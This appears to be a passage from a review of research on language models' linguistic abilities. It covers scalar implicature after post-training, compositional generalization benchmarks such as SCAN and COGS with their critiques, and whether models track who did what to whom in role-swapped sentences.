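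R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the clearest counterexample to any simple account of how training stages affect pragmatic inference. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a smaller model on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. In OLMo-3, training on such traces came with a large fall in how often the model chose "not all", but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B chose it more than twice as often as the base model in the comparison. Kou and colleagues give such comparisons less weight because a distilled model differs from its base model in more than its training stage.

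The test also had only 26 to 33 items for each word. OLMo-3's fall from 75.6% to 39.7% on "some" is a difference of about nine answers, and differences of a few points mean very little. A bias toward "yes" could have raised the base model's score, though it can't have answered "yes" to everything, because it gave the pragmatic answer for only 39.5% of the adjective pairs. The later versions of OLMo-3 were at a disadvantage because they had been trained to reason before answering, which this test didn't allow.

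Each version in a series starts from the weights of the previous one, so something in the training stage between them must have changed the answers. It could have been the choice of problems, the style of the solutions, the amount of training or the format of the answers. Kou and colleagues rightly describe these comparisons as correlational. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train copies of one base model, varying only one of these factors.

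### Losing a reading and losing an ability

Even a well-established fall in "not all" answers would not mean that a model had lost the ability to make the inference. Both readings of "some" are permissible, and the choice depends on how the listener understands the question. When OLMo-3 was trained on reasoning traces, its "not all" answers fell, but its accuracy on indirect replies rose from 67.0% to 76.8%. A general loss of pragmatic ability should have lowered both.

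Kou and colleagues found a more direct sign that the ability survives. When they started Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, the model chose "not all" for 44.9% of the items, compared with 1.3% when it thought normally and 39.7% when it didn't think at all. The figure was only 11.5% with a sentence of the same length about careful reasoning, and 5.1% with one about what the words strictly entail. One sentence can't have taught the model to infer "not all" from "some", so the model must already have had that ability.

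Whether "not all" is the better answer also depends on what the speaker knows. The researchers wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either all the objects or only some, and human judges found "some" misleading only when she had checked them all. Most models made little use of this difference. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4.2 points between the two situations. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whose answers differed by 84 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort. For the other models, a high score on "not all" may reflect a learned association more than reasoning about the speaker, and a lower score after post-training may mean only that the association has weakened.

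Post-training that targets pragmatic inference can also strengthen it. *Understand the Implication* (2025) trained models on written-out reasoning about indirect answers, through both imitation and preference tuning. *PragReST* (2026) has a model generate its own practice problems and learn from counterfactual reasoning about them. Kou and colleagues tested a PragReST-trained version of Qwen3-8B. With thinking on, it chose "not all" for 19.2% of the items and "not both" for 21.2%, while the ordinary version was at or near zero on both. With thinking off, the ordinary version chose them 29.5% and 37.4% of the time, so the training restored only part of what thinking had removed. On indirect replies, the two versions did about equally well with thinking on, at 82.1% for the PragReST-trained version and 83.5% for the ordinary one.

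## Can models recombine familiar parts in new ways?

Someone who has just learned the verb "skip" can understand "skip backwards" without an example of it. To test a network for this kind of compositional generalization, researchers train it on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on others. They need to know every sentence the network has seen, so much of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than a chatbot, trained on miniature languages.

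### SCAN and COGS

In SCAN, a test introduced in Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2018), a network must translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look opposite left twice" becomes TURN LEFT, TURN LEFT, LOOK, TURN LEFT, TURN LEFT, LOOK. In the best-known version, the training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appear in many longer commands. The test then includes commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The recurrent networks in the 2018 study, an older design that reads one word at a time, did well when the test commands closely resembled the training commands but failed badly when the test required combining words systematically. Transformers had the same trouble, and Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) reports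 that a standard transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong.

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's *COGS* (2020) uses something closer to English. The network translates sentences into logical formulas, so "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula for an eating event with the hedgehog as its agent. Some tests are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a new position. "Hedgehog" is always a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", which requires what Hadley called strong systematicity. Other tests are structural. In training, phrases like "on the plate" appear only inside objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test they appear inside subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned".

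Kim and Linzen's networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of those with new combinations. Copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights got noticeably different scores. The structural tests were harder than the lexical ones, and Kim and Linzen suggested that networks would need a stronger built-in bias towards structure to do well. Later transformers did much better on the lexical tests, often scoring above 90%, but stayed at or near zero on the structural ones.

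### Is it fair to hold out a whole structure?

We can expect a learner to find a rule only if the training examples give some reason to prefer it. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, illustrate this with English adjectives. People say both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but they say "the cat is asleep" and never "the asleep cat". Someone who has seen an adjective only after "is" can't tell whether it can also go before a noun. Similarly, if "on the plate" appears only inside grammatical objects in a network's training examples, the network might reasonably learn that such phrases belong only there.

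Jabbar and colleagues compared this structural test with an easy lexical one, in which names that appear only on their own in training appear as subjects and objects in testing. Their transformer got 98% on the lexical test and 0% on the structural one. They argue that the lexical test is easy because a held-out name such as Paula has the same kind of formula as every other name, and the network has seen other names as subjects and objects. When they gave Paula a formula shaped like a verb's in a revised version of COGS, accuracy with held-out names as subjects fell from 92% to 3%. When they instead removed all names from subject position in training, it fell to 22%.

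Jabbar and colleagues also raised accuracy on the hard test from 4% to 87% by adding training sentences with "beside" phrases in the subject, although "in" and "on" phrases still appeared only in objects. T5, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, reached 76% after training on the task. They conclude that the original test is unfair and that researchers should use pretrained models when comparing networks with people.

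People may not need such help. Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults an invented language in which adjectives described only grammatical objects, and the adults extended them to subjects more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults already knew a language, whereas the networks started with nothing. This seems reasonable, since almost any adult knows that the same kinds of phrase can be subjects and objects.

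Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, reject the idea that structural tests are unfair. They kept phrases like "in the oven" out of subjects in all the training data, but added other kinds of noun phrase. The table shows how accuracy on subjects containing such phrases changed. Each row includes the additions above it.

| Training sentences | Accuracy |
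|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, with "on a mat" only in objects | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "eating a bone" added to subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases added to objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Moisio and colleagues had enlarged the first training set to match the largest one, so the improvement didn't come from having more text. Tenses make sentences more varied without adding new kinds of noun phrase, and their effect was small compared with the variation between runs.

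The third row is the most informative because it isn't obvious why seeing more kinds of *object* should help the network handle a new kind of subject. If "eating a bone" appears as both a subject and an object, the network has evidence that whatever can go in one position can go in the other. In an earlier experiment with the original COGS formulas, adding these phrases only to subjects left accuracy at 0.2%, while adding them to both positions raised it to 32%.

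Jabbar and colleagues are right that the original training set lacked the evidence the network needed, so we can conclude little from the zero scores about what transformers can learn. But Moisio and colleagues supplied that evidence without showing the network any examples of the held-out structure, so a structural test can be fair if the rest of the training text is varied enough. They add that the answers to the other two structural tests in COGS contain variable names that never appear in training, which makes those tests practically impossible.

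Moisio and colleagues also made 120 versions of the SCAN training set, most almost equal in size. They held out a verb and two kinds of larger structure, and varied how many other verbs and structures the network saw. Accuracy for all three rose from about 0–3% with few alternatives to 60–90% with many, and the verb was not significantly easier than the structures. However, adding the wrong kind of variety could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" was 93%, but it fell to 76% when the researchers also added 90 kinds of verb phrase, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

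These experiments also cast doubt on a common measure of how hard a test is. Daniel Keysers and colleagues had found that networks do worse when the combinations in the test differ more from those in training. In Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments, accuracy rose as this difference grew. Adding nonsense verbs makes the training set less like the test, but it also gives the network more evidence of how verbs in general behave.

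### Practice with invented words

Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a network practice in learning new words. One test item, from the supplement to Lake and Baroni's article, has 14 examples in an invented language, including these:

- dax → yellow; fep → red; blicket → pink; gazzer → green
- blicket wif → pink pink pink
- blicket zup fep → pink red pink
- blicket kiki fep → red pink

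The network then has to translate "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". A person might reason as follows:

1. "Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax wif" is yellow yellow yellow.
2. "Zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "gazzer zup fep" is green red green.
3. "Kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it. The answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

None of the 14 examples combines "gazzer" with another word, and none has an answer longer than four colours. The network therefore has to use a word in a new way and produce a longer answer than any in the examples.

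To prepare a small transformer for this, Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 other languages:

1. A program invents a language with four colour words and three words that rearrange or repeat colours.
2. The program writes examples and queries in that language.
3. The transformer receives a query together with all the examples, as one long input, and produces a sequence of colours.
4. The training algorithm compares this with the target answer and adjusts the weights.
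5. The program moves on to another language, where "dax" might mean green or "repeat five times".

Because the words keep changing their meanings, storing those meanings in the weights doesn't help the network, so it has to learn to infer them from the examples. In the test, the weights stay fixed, and the language has a set of rules that never occurred together in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that this closely resembles how a large language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and that the method might be better described as a kind of pretraining.

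Lake and Baroni taught the language to 25 people, who learned it in stages and could see the examples while they answered. The participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The best network got everything right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities instead, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as giving one colour for every word.

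The match with people is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network on answers that included typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The perfect score also came from the best of ten training runs, although the average run still got 92.9%.

The method did very well on the older lexical tests. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on the "jump" commands in SCAN, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the lexical tests in COGS. The researchers created practice tasks for these tests by shuffling the meanings of words within the benchmark. This gave the network no practice with new structures, and the network still got every item wrong on the structural tests in COGS and on SCAN commands with longer answers.

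### How systematic is the trained network?

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples, generated 100 random queries, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

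Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one of the failures. Lake and Baroni had tested "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", and the network answered it correctly. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the first word with one that the examples had combined with other words, as in "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The right answer is green green green yellow green yellow, but the network gave the right pattern for only 46% of the assignments. Another 24% of its answers would have been right if it had grouped the words differently, and 30% made no sense under any grouping.

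Goodale and Mascarenhas call the new query a very minor variation, but it is a harder test. The answer to the original query is six greens however one groups the words, so a network could get it right without grouping them correctly. That makes success on the original less informative, but answers to the new query that fit no grouping are still errors.

Accuracy also depended on which colour the network had seen only in isolation. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, though the colours are arbitrary symbols and should make no difference. Lake suggested in private correspondence that the order of the examples might be the cause. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them, accuracy rose for every colour, but it still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. As they say, the improvement is also a sign of fragility, because the order of the examples should not matter either.

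The last set of tests changed the rule for "wif". The network could learn to repeat a colour from two to eight times, though it did worse on the longer repetitions. It could not learn to produce a colour just once or nine times, even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. All the rules in its training had produced between two and eight colours.

Lake and Baroni found that the network could learn 26 new rules with over 99% accuracy, but all of them produced eight colours. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network without any rules that produced four colours, it could not reliably learn such rules afterwards. A new rule seems to be much easier for the network to learn when its length is familiar than when its length is new, even if the new length is in the middle of the range.

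Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. They found that of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network, 179 used a set of rules that had already occurred in training, if you ignore which word stood for which colour or rule. On the worst of these languages, the network got only 41% of the queries right. It confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times", apparently because the only example of the first also contained the second. Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version that had learned to imitate human mistakes, so it may have been taught some of its errors.

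Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that the method does not automatically extend to kinds of generalization the network hasn't practised. The failure with nine repetitions confirms this. The results for colours and random queries are more damaging, because they concern the kind of problem the network had practised. However, neither group of critics tested people on the new queries. People made mistakes on almost a fifth of the original queries. They seem very unlikely to do worse with yellow, but nobody has measured how far the network falls short of people on the other new queries.

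### More data, larger networks and enough coverage

Models may not need special training to recombine familiar parts. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention, on families of tasks built from shared modules. In a typical case there were 16 modules, and each task was a small mathematical function that added together up to three of them in varying strengths. That allows 696 sets of modules, before counting the strengths. The network received an input and a description of the task, and had to compute the function's output. The researchers trained it on some combinations and tested it on others.

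Large enough networks trained on enough tasks made almost perfect predictions on held-out combinations, whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence, or just some examples of inputs and outputs. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks did better, even though they also have more room to memorize.

Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A network that memorizes every combination must grow exponentially as tasks combine more modules, but they prove that a general solution can approximate all the combinations with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof shows that this solution exists, but not that training will find it.

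The training tasks also have to cover the possibilities well enough, which for this family of tasks means meeting two conditions:

- **Compositional support:** every module has a non-zero probability of appearing in a training task.
- **Connected support:** no subset of the modules appears only in isolation from the rest.

Suppose the modules are A, B, C and D. Training on A with B and on C with D satisfies the first condition but not the second, because the two pairs share no module. Adding B with C connects them. Without that link, two different sets of modules could produce identical training data but give different results for A with C, so no learner could know which was right. This is the point Jabbar and colleagues make about fairness, with a proof for one kind of task. Redhardt and colleagues also found that networks did worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially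 common.

Meeting the conditions is not always enough. The hard COGS test arguably meets them, if the modules are the two positions and the two kinds of noun phrase. The training sentences contain simple subjects, simple objects and objects with phrases like "on the plate", so every part appears and all are connected. Transformers still scored zero, and one likely reason is that two kinds of phrase are too few to reveal a general rule. Redhardt and colleagues' networks generalized better as the number of modules rose, and Moisio and colleagues' transformers improved as they saw more kinds of noun phrase.

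When the networks succeeded, Redhardt and colleagues could train a linear probe to identify a task's modules and their strengths from the hidden states. The better a network generalized, the more accurate the probe was. In networks that failed, this information could disappear in the deeper layers even when the input explicitly listed the modules. The researchers also found that the things in a prompt tended to be harder to identify from a text-to-image model's hidden states when the model often failed to combine them.

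These results are good evidence that a network doesn't need built-in symbols to recombine parts. But the tasks don't involve roles, which are essential to sentences. Adding A to B gives the same function as adding B to A, just as adding the vectors for John and Mary gives the same sum in either order, whereas "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" mean different things. The experiment therefore can't show whether plain networks would learn to keep track of roles as easily.

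### Tests of large language models

Researchers can't easily test a large language model on combinations it hasn't seen, because its training text already contains most ordinary ones. Using invented words makes it unlikely that the model has seen the answers. But many tests let a model succeed in more than one way, for instance because the same structure keeps repeating, as Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

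Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on their colour language in 2023. It scored 58% when the examples ran from shortest to longest and all ten queries were in one prompt, 39% when each query had its own prompt, and 14% when the queries were together but everything was in random order. People averaged 80.7%. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58% as evidence against the idea that varied pretraining makes a model systematic. That was a fair point about GPT-4, but the model is more than three years old, and its score is weak evidence about current ones.

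Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard tested 12 models from four families in *From Words to Worlds* (2024). Larger models were generally better at combining parts, but instruction tuning, a form of post-training, often made models worse at it. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), Philipp Mondorf and colleagues tested the same ability with shapes on a grid instead of words. A model sees transformations such as shifts and rotations and has to predict the result of a new combination. A network with only 5.7 million weights, trained with Lake and Baroni's method, beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini. Those three models are now outdated, and unlike the small network, they had not been trained on this kind of problem, so the result is better evidence for the value of such training than for the limits of language models.

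Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting on grammar and meaning. It correctly handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. The researchers then told it that "glart" was both a kind of creature and a verb meaning to please. It accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", which has one word too many, and even a version with three extra words. The model may have failed to apply a familiar structure to a new word, or it may simply have been bad at noticing extra words, since the researchers changed the word and added extra ones at the same time.

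O3-mini also had trouble breaking rules on purpose. When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine at first but makes no sense. Linguists call such sentences comparative illusions because they fool people too, so this mistake gives little evidence that the model differs from humans.

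In another test, the model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences, but also rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical. One was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which they defend by saying that Saul might be a prize, such as a pet or a robot. Many English speakers would probably reject it too. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deep learning has hit a wall with compositionality, but they used few items and asked each question only three times. They found some odd errors in one small model from early 2025, which is not enough to show that such errors are unavoidable in language models or to support the title's claim about ChatGPT in general.

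## Do models distinguish sentences whose roles are swapped?

The simplest way to recombine the words of a sentence is to swap two nouns, as in "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger". This pair strictly tests whether a model identifies who did what to whom, because either animal is about as likely to punch the other. A reader who ignores the structure has to guess and will be right about half the time.

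"The mailman bit the dog" is a different kind of test, because world knowledge suggests the wrong answer. A reader who goes by plausibility will get most sentences like this wrong and most sentences like "the dog bit the mailman" right, so the gap between the two scores measures how much the reader relies on plausibility. Errors are harder to interpret, though, because a sensible reader might suspect the writer mixed up the nouns.

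In both examples, a reader could also succeed by assuming that the first noun is the agent, so researchers include passives as well.

### The early results

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested two versions of BERT on 88 unfinished sentences from an experiment with people. One pair was "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" and "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had". "Served" is a good next word for the first sentence but not for the second. The larger version of BERT gave the expected word a higher probability in the right sentence for 86.4% of the pairs, so its predictions did depend on the order of the nouns. But the difference was above 0.01 for only 43.2% of the pairs. When people completed the sentences, the share choosing the expected word differed by 0.233 on average. BERT also gave "served" the highest probability of any word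 in both example sentences.

People's immediate reactions aren't very sensitive to roles either. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain produces a response that usually reflects how unexpected the word is. Ettinger chose these sentences because, in the original experiment, this response was about the same for both orders. People with more time clearly preferred the right order. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) repeated several experiments of this kind on language models. The models could tell plausible verbs from implausible ones, but none reproduced the pattern of people's real-time predictions.

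A model can do well on many tasks while making little use of word order. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports on training BERT-style models on sentences whose words had been shuffled to various degrees. The researchers concluded that such models succeed mostly because they learn statistics about which words occur together, which are a useful starting point for later training on specific tasks. This is as much a criticism of the tasks as of the models, and the researchers called for harder tasks.

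Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, studied sentences whose meaning does depend on word order. They trained probes on ordinary sentences to tell from a noun's hidden state whether it was a subject or an object. Then they swapped the nouns to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the early layers of BERT and GPT-2, the hidden states mostly reflected the word itself, so a noun that is usually a subject looked like one in any position. In later layers, the probes classified the nouns accurately in both the original and the swapped sentences. When the researchers shuffled the words by up to two places, the probes were close to chance on nouns in unusual roles, so the rough order of the nouns was not enough to identify their roles. However, the probes were trained to identify subjects and objects,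 which don't always correspond to agents and patients, since the subject of a passive sentence is the patient.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models without post-training assigned to whole sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" than to ones like "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, with pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The second pair is harder partly because a boy could tutor a nanny, and some of the models' errors were on items that people also found ambiguous. Getting these pairs right requires knowledge of which events are typical as well as who did what.

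Even the preference for possible events is less reliable than it first seemed. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which every model tested, including Llama 3, did worse than chance. The models tended to assign a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer giving it one, presumably because brakes have more to do with cars. This association can't explain the results for the teacher and the laptop, since both of those sentences contain the same words.

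### Which sentences are most alike?

In their first experiment, Denning and colleagues wrote 94 sentences where plausibility is no help, and made four variants of each. These are the variants of "The lawyer saved the author":

| Change | Variant |
|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer |
| Passive, with the same roles | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Roles swapped | The author saved the lawyer |
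| All three changes | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The researchers ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and an 8-billion-weight model called Persimmon, all without post-training. From each model they took the hidden state of a single token that can draw on the whole sentence, which was a special marker in BERT and the final full stop in the others. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each variant's hidden state and the original's. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction.

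In all four models, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive was, even though the passive describes the same event. The effect was least consistent in Llama 2, where it held for an estimated 77% to 91% of the sentence sets. The main result also held in other layers and when the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. Both the swapped sentence and the passive were closer to the original than the version with near-synonyms was, probably because they shared the original's nouns and verb.

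The researchers also asked people to rate the sentences' similarity from 1 to 100, and analysed the ratings from 117 of those people. They showed the opposite pattern, rating the passive as much more similar to the original than the swapped sentence was, and about as similar as the one with near-synonyms. They rated the swapped sentence as no more similar to the original than the one with all three changes.

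The difference is striking, but the two measures are not equivalent. When people judge how similar two sentences are, they usually think about what the sentences mean. The models were not asked to judge similarity. Cosine similarity depends on everything in the hidden state, including whatever helps predict the next word, and the roles may be only a small part of that.

Suppose a hidden state consists of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1. Ten record who the agent is, 30 record the grammatical construction, and 60 record the words. Swapping the roles changes the sign of ten numbers, which gives a cosine similarity to the original of (90 − 10) / 100, or 0.8. Making the sentence passive changes the sign of 30, which gives (70 − 30) / 100, or 0.4. The swapped sentence is closer to the original than the passive is, even though the ten numbers identify the agent perfectly and later layers could use them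 whenever the text required it.

### Searching for the roles

For this reason, Denning and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether any part of the models represented the roles. They trained classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. With simple actives and passives, a classifier could have succeeded without information about the roles, just by checking whether the nouns came in opposite orders and whether exactly one sentence contained "by".

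To prevent this, the researchers used sentences about giving, which English can express in many ways. Their 12 structures included "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". They wrote each one with the man as the giver and again with the woman as the giver. With 50 sets of words, this made 1,200 sentences. They trained each classifier on ten of the structures and tested it on pairs made from the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible choices of the two test structures.

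The classifiers that used hidden states did poorly. Many were significantly better than chance (50%), but most scored below 60%. The fifth layer of GPT-2 gave the best result, with an average of about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers had held out, and for about a third of the combinations it was no better than chance. The classifier had apparently learned something that applied to only some structures.

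Attention heads gave much better results. The researchers could test these only in BERT, because in the other models a word can't draw on later words. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they recorded how much the verb and the three nouns drew on each other. Using the best head, a classifier judged 79% of the pairs correctly, and it did about equally well however much the two structures differed. In this head, the verb drew more on the agent than on the patient, and the patient drew more on the agent than the agent did on the patient. This was true of most structures, wherever the agent came in the sentence.

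The method may explain part of the weak result for hidden states. The classifier was linear, and its input was one sentence's hidden state minus the other's. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting gives 0 for two sentences with the same roles, and 2 or −2 for two sentences with opposite roles. A linear classifier can only apply a single cut-off, and no cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2. So the classifier could fail even if the hidden states recorded the roles perfectly. But the classifier for attention heads had a similar limitation and still did well, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

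The comparison with people is also limited, because similarity ratings are an imperfect measure of whether people distinguish the roles. Of the people who rated pairs of these sentences, 70.3% gave higher ratings to pairs with the same roles than to pairs with opposite roles. Denning and colleagues treat this as a rough equivalent of accuracy, which would put BERT's best head ahead of people. However, someone who knows who gave the milk may still consider two sentences similar because both are about a man, a woman and some milk.

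The experiment shows that word prediction alone can teach BERT to track agents and patients. It doesn't show whether BERT uses this head when it predicts words, a question the researchers leave for later work. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) found some role information in the hidden states of much smaller models after pretraining. But they used natural sentences, where the roles can often be guessed from the words alone.

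### Asking who did it

A model that can identify who punched whom must be using information about roles, wherever in the network that information is. The larger models of 2025 and 2026 can usually identify this when the sentence is simple, but the smaller ones often can't.

Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, tested models that process both text and pictures. One of their tests, which used only text, described a man in red and a man in blue, one of whom was doing something to the other, such as pushing, feeding or photographing him. Either man could plausibly be the agent. The model had to say who was performing the action, and it answered each question twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for sentences that mentioned the patient first, which in English were passives.

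| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7 | 87.5 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.4 | 59.1 | 100 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.3 | 45.5 | 95.5 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Qwen3-VL-8B got only four of the 24 English passives right. Guessing would have given about 12, so the model must have tended to choose whichever man the sentence mentioned first. MiniCPM's score is harder to interpret because the researchers marked the model wrong whenever its two answers to the same question disagreed, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored zero.

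The three largest models got every English passive right, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B had trouble with German. German can put the patient first without using a passive, and the article then marks the roles, with "der Mann" for the man acting and "den Mann" for the man affected. A model can evidently learn how one language marks roles without learning how another does. Abtahi and Maksud also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which generally scored high but varied somewhat between languages. These are the newest commercial models in any of the tests described here, and their scores give little reason to think that leading models still have serious trouble with simple swapped sentences.

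A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model can't work out the roles. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on the English passives when it had to judge whether they matched a picture. In Japanese, InternVL3.5-8B identified the agent almost perfectly from the sentence alone and from the picture alone, but was right only 54.5% of the time when it had to compare the two. It labeled 90.3% of the mismatched pairs as matches, so a tendency to answer yes caused at least some of its errors.

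### When the roles are implausible

Plausibility can still mislead a model that handles simple sentences well. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested this with sentences containing up to six nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. The paper also used sentences with the same structures but unlikely events, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

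The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, correctly answered the easiest questions, such as who chased the cat and what the dog did.

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

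Without reasoning, Claude could rely on sentence structure when there was one nested clause, but it relied more on plausibility as the sentences became more complex. Reasoning removed most of Claude's difference between plausible and implausible sentences, but it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek more on the plausible ones. In one case, Gemini chose the grammatically wrong verb in its written reasoning because that verb made better sense with the noun.

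The implausible sentences also contain unusual verbs such as "echolocated", so the two sets differ in more than plausibility. The sentences are also very hard for people. The researchers asked 24 volunteers about sentences with up to four nested clauses. As nesting increased, accuracy on the plausible ones fell from 83% to 67% and then 39%, before rising to 72%. Each level had only one sentence of each kind, and only three people answered questions about each sentence, so the results are too erratic to show whether people rely on plausibility less than the models do.

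Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. To make the task harder, they inserted sums between the words in some versions, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to either ignore the sums or solve them as well as answer the question.

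OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout, with small drops on some kinds of implausible sentence when they had to solve the sums. GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences fell more clearly when it had to solve the sums. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did about as badly when they could ignore the sums, so the extra text probably lowered their accuracy, rather than the work of solving the sums. Errors were especially common with passives and with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where a small word such as "by" or "to" determines the roles.

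These scores overstate how well the models handle swapped roles in general, because Emura and Sugawara dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80% without the arithmetic. This screening removed two of the original eight constructions for every model and also for people, so those two may just be difficult. People also relied slightly more on plausibility when they had to do arithmetic. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, although only 14 participants remained after screening. A model that falls back on plausibility while doing arithmetic may therefore be making the same kind of mistake as a person.

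Another common human mistake is to give a noun two roles when the sentence gives it only one. In "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", the child runs, but there is no statement that the man was hunting the child. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that models often misread sentences like this. The best one, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 78% of the questions correctly. That model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

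### A verb that nobody has met before

A model could get the roles right in "the panther was punched by the tiger" because it has often seen "punched" in the passive. If it has learned the passive as a general pattern, it should also get the roles right with a verb it has seen only in the active. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested this with an invented verb, "blorked".

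Participants saw sentences with two gaps, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", and had to drag a noun into the correct gap. They could only guess at first, but learned from feedback that white things blork and red things get blorked. As far as the researchers know, no English verb works like this, so participants couldn't treat "blorked" as another word for something familiar. Some practice sentences put the object first to keep participants from relying on noun order. The test gave no feedback and included passives, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

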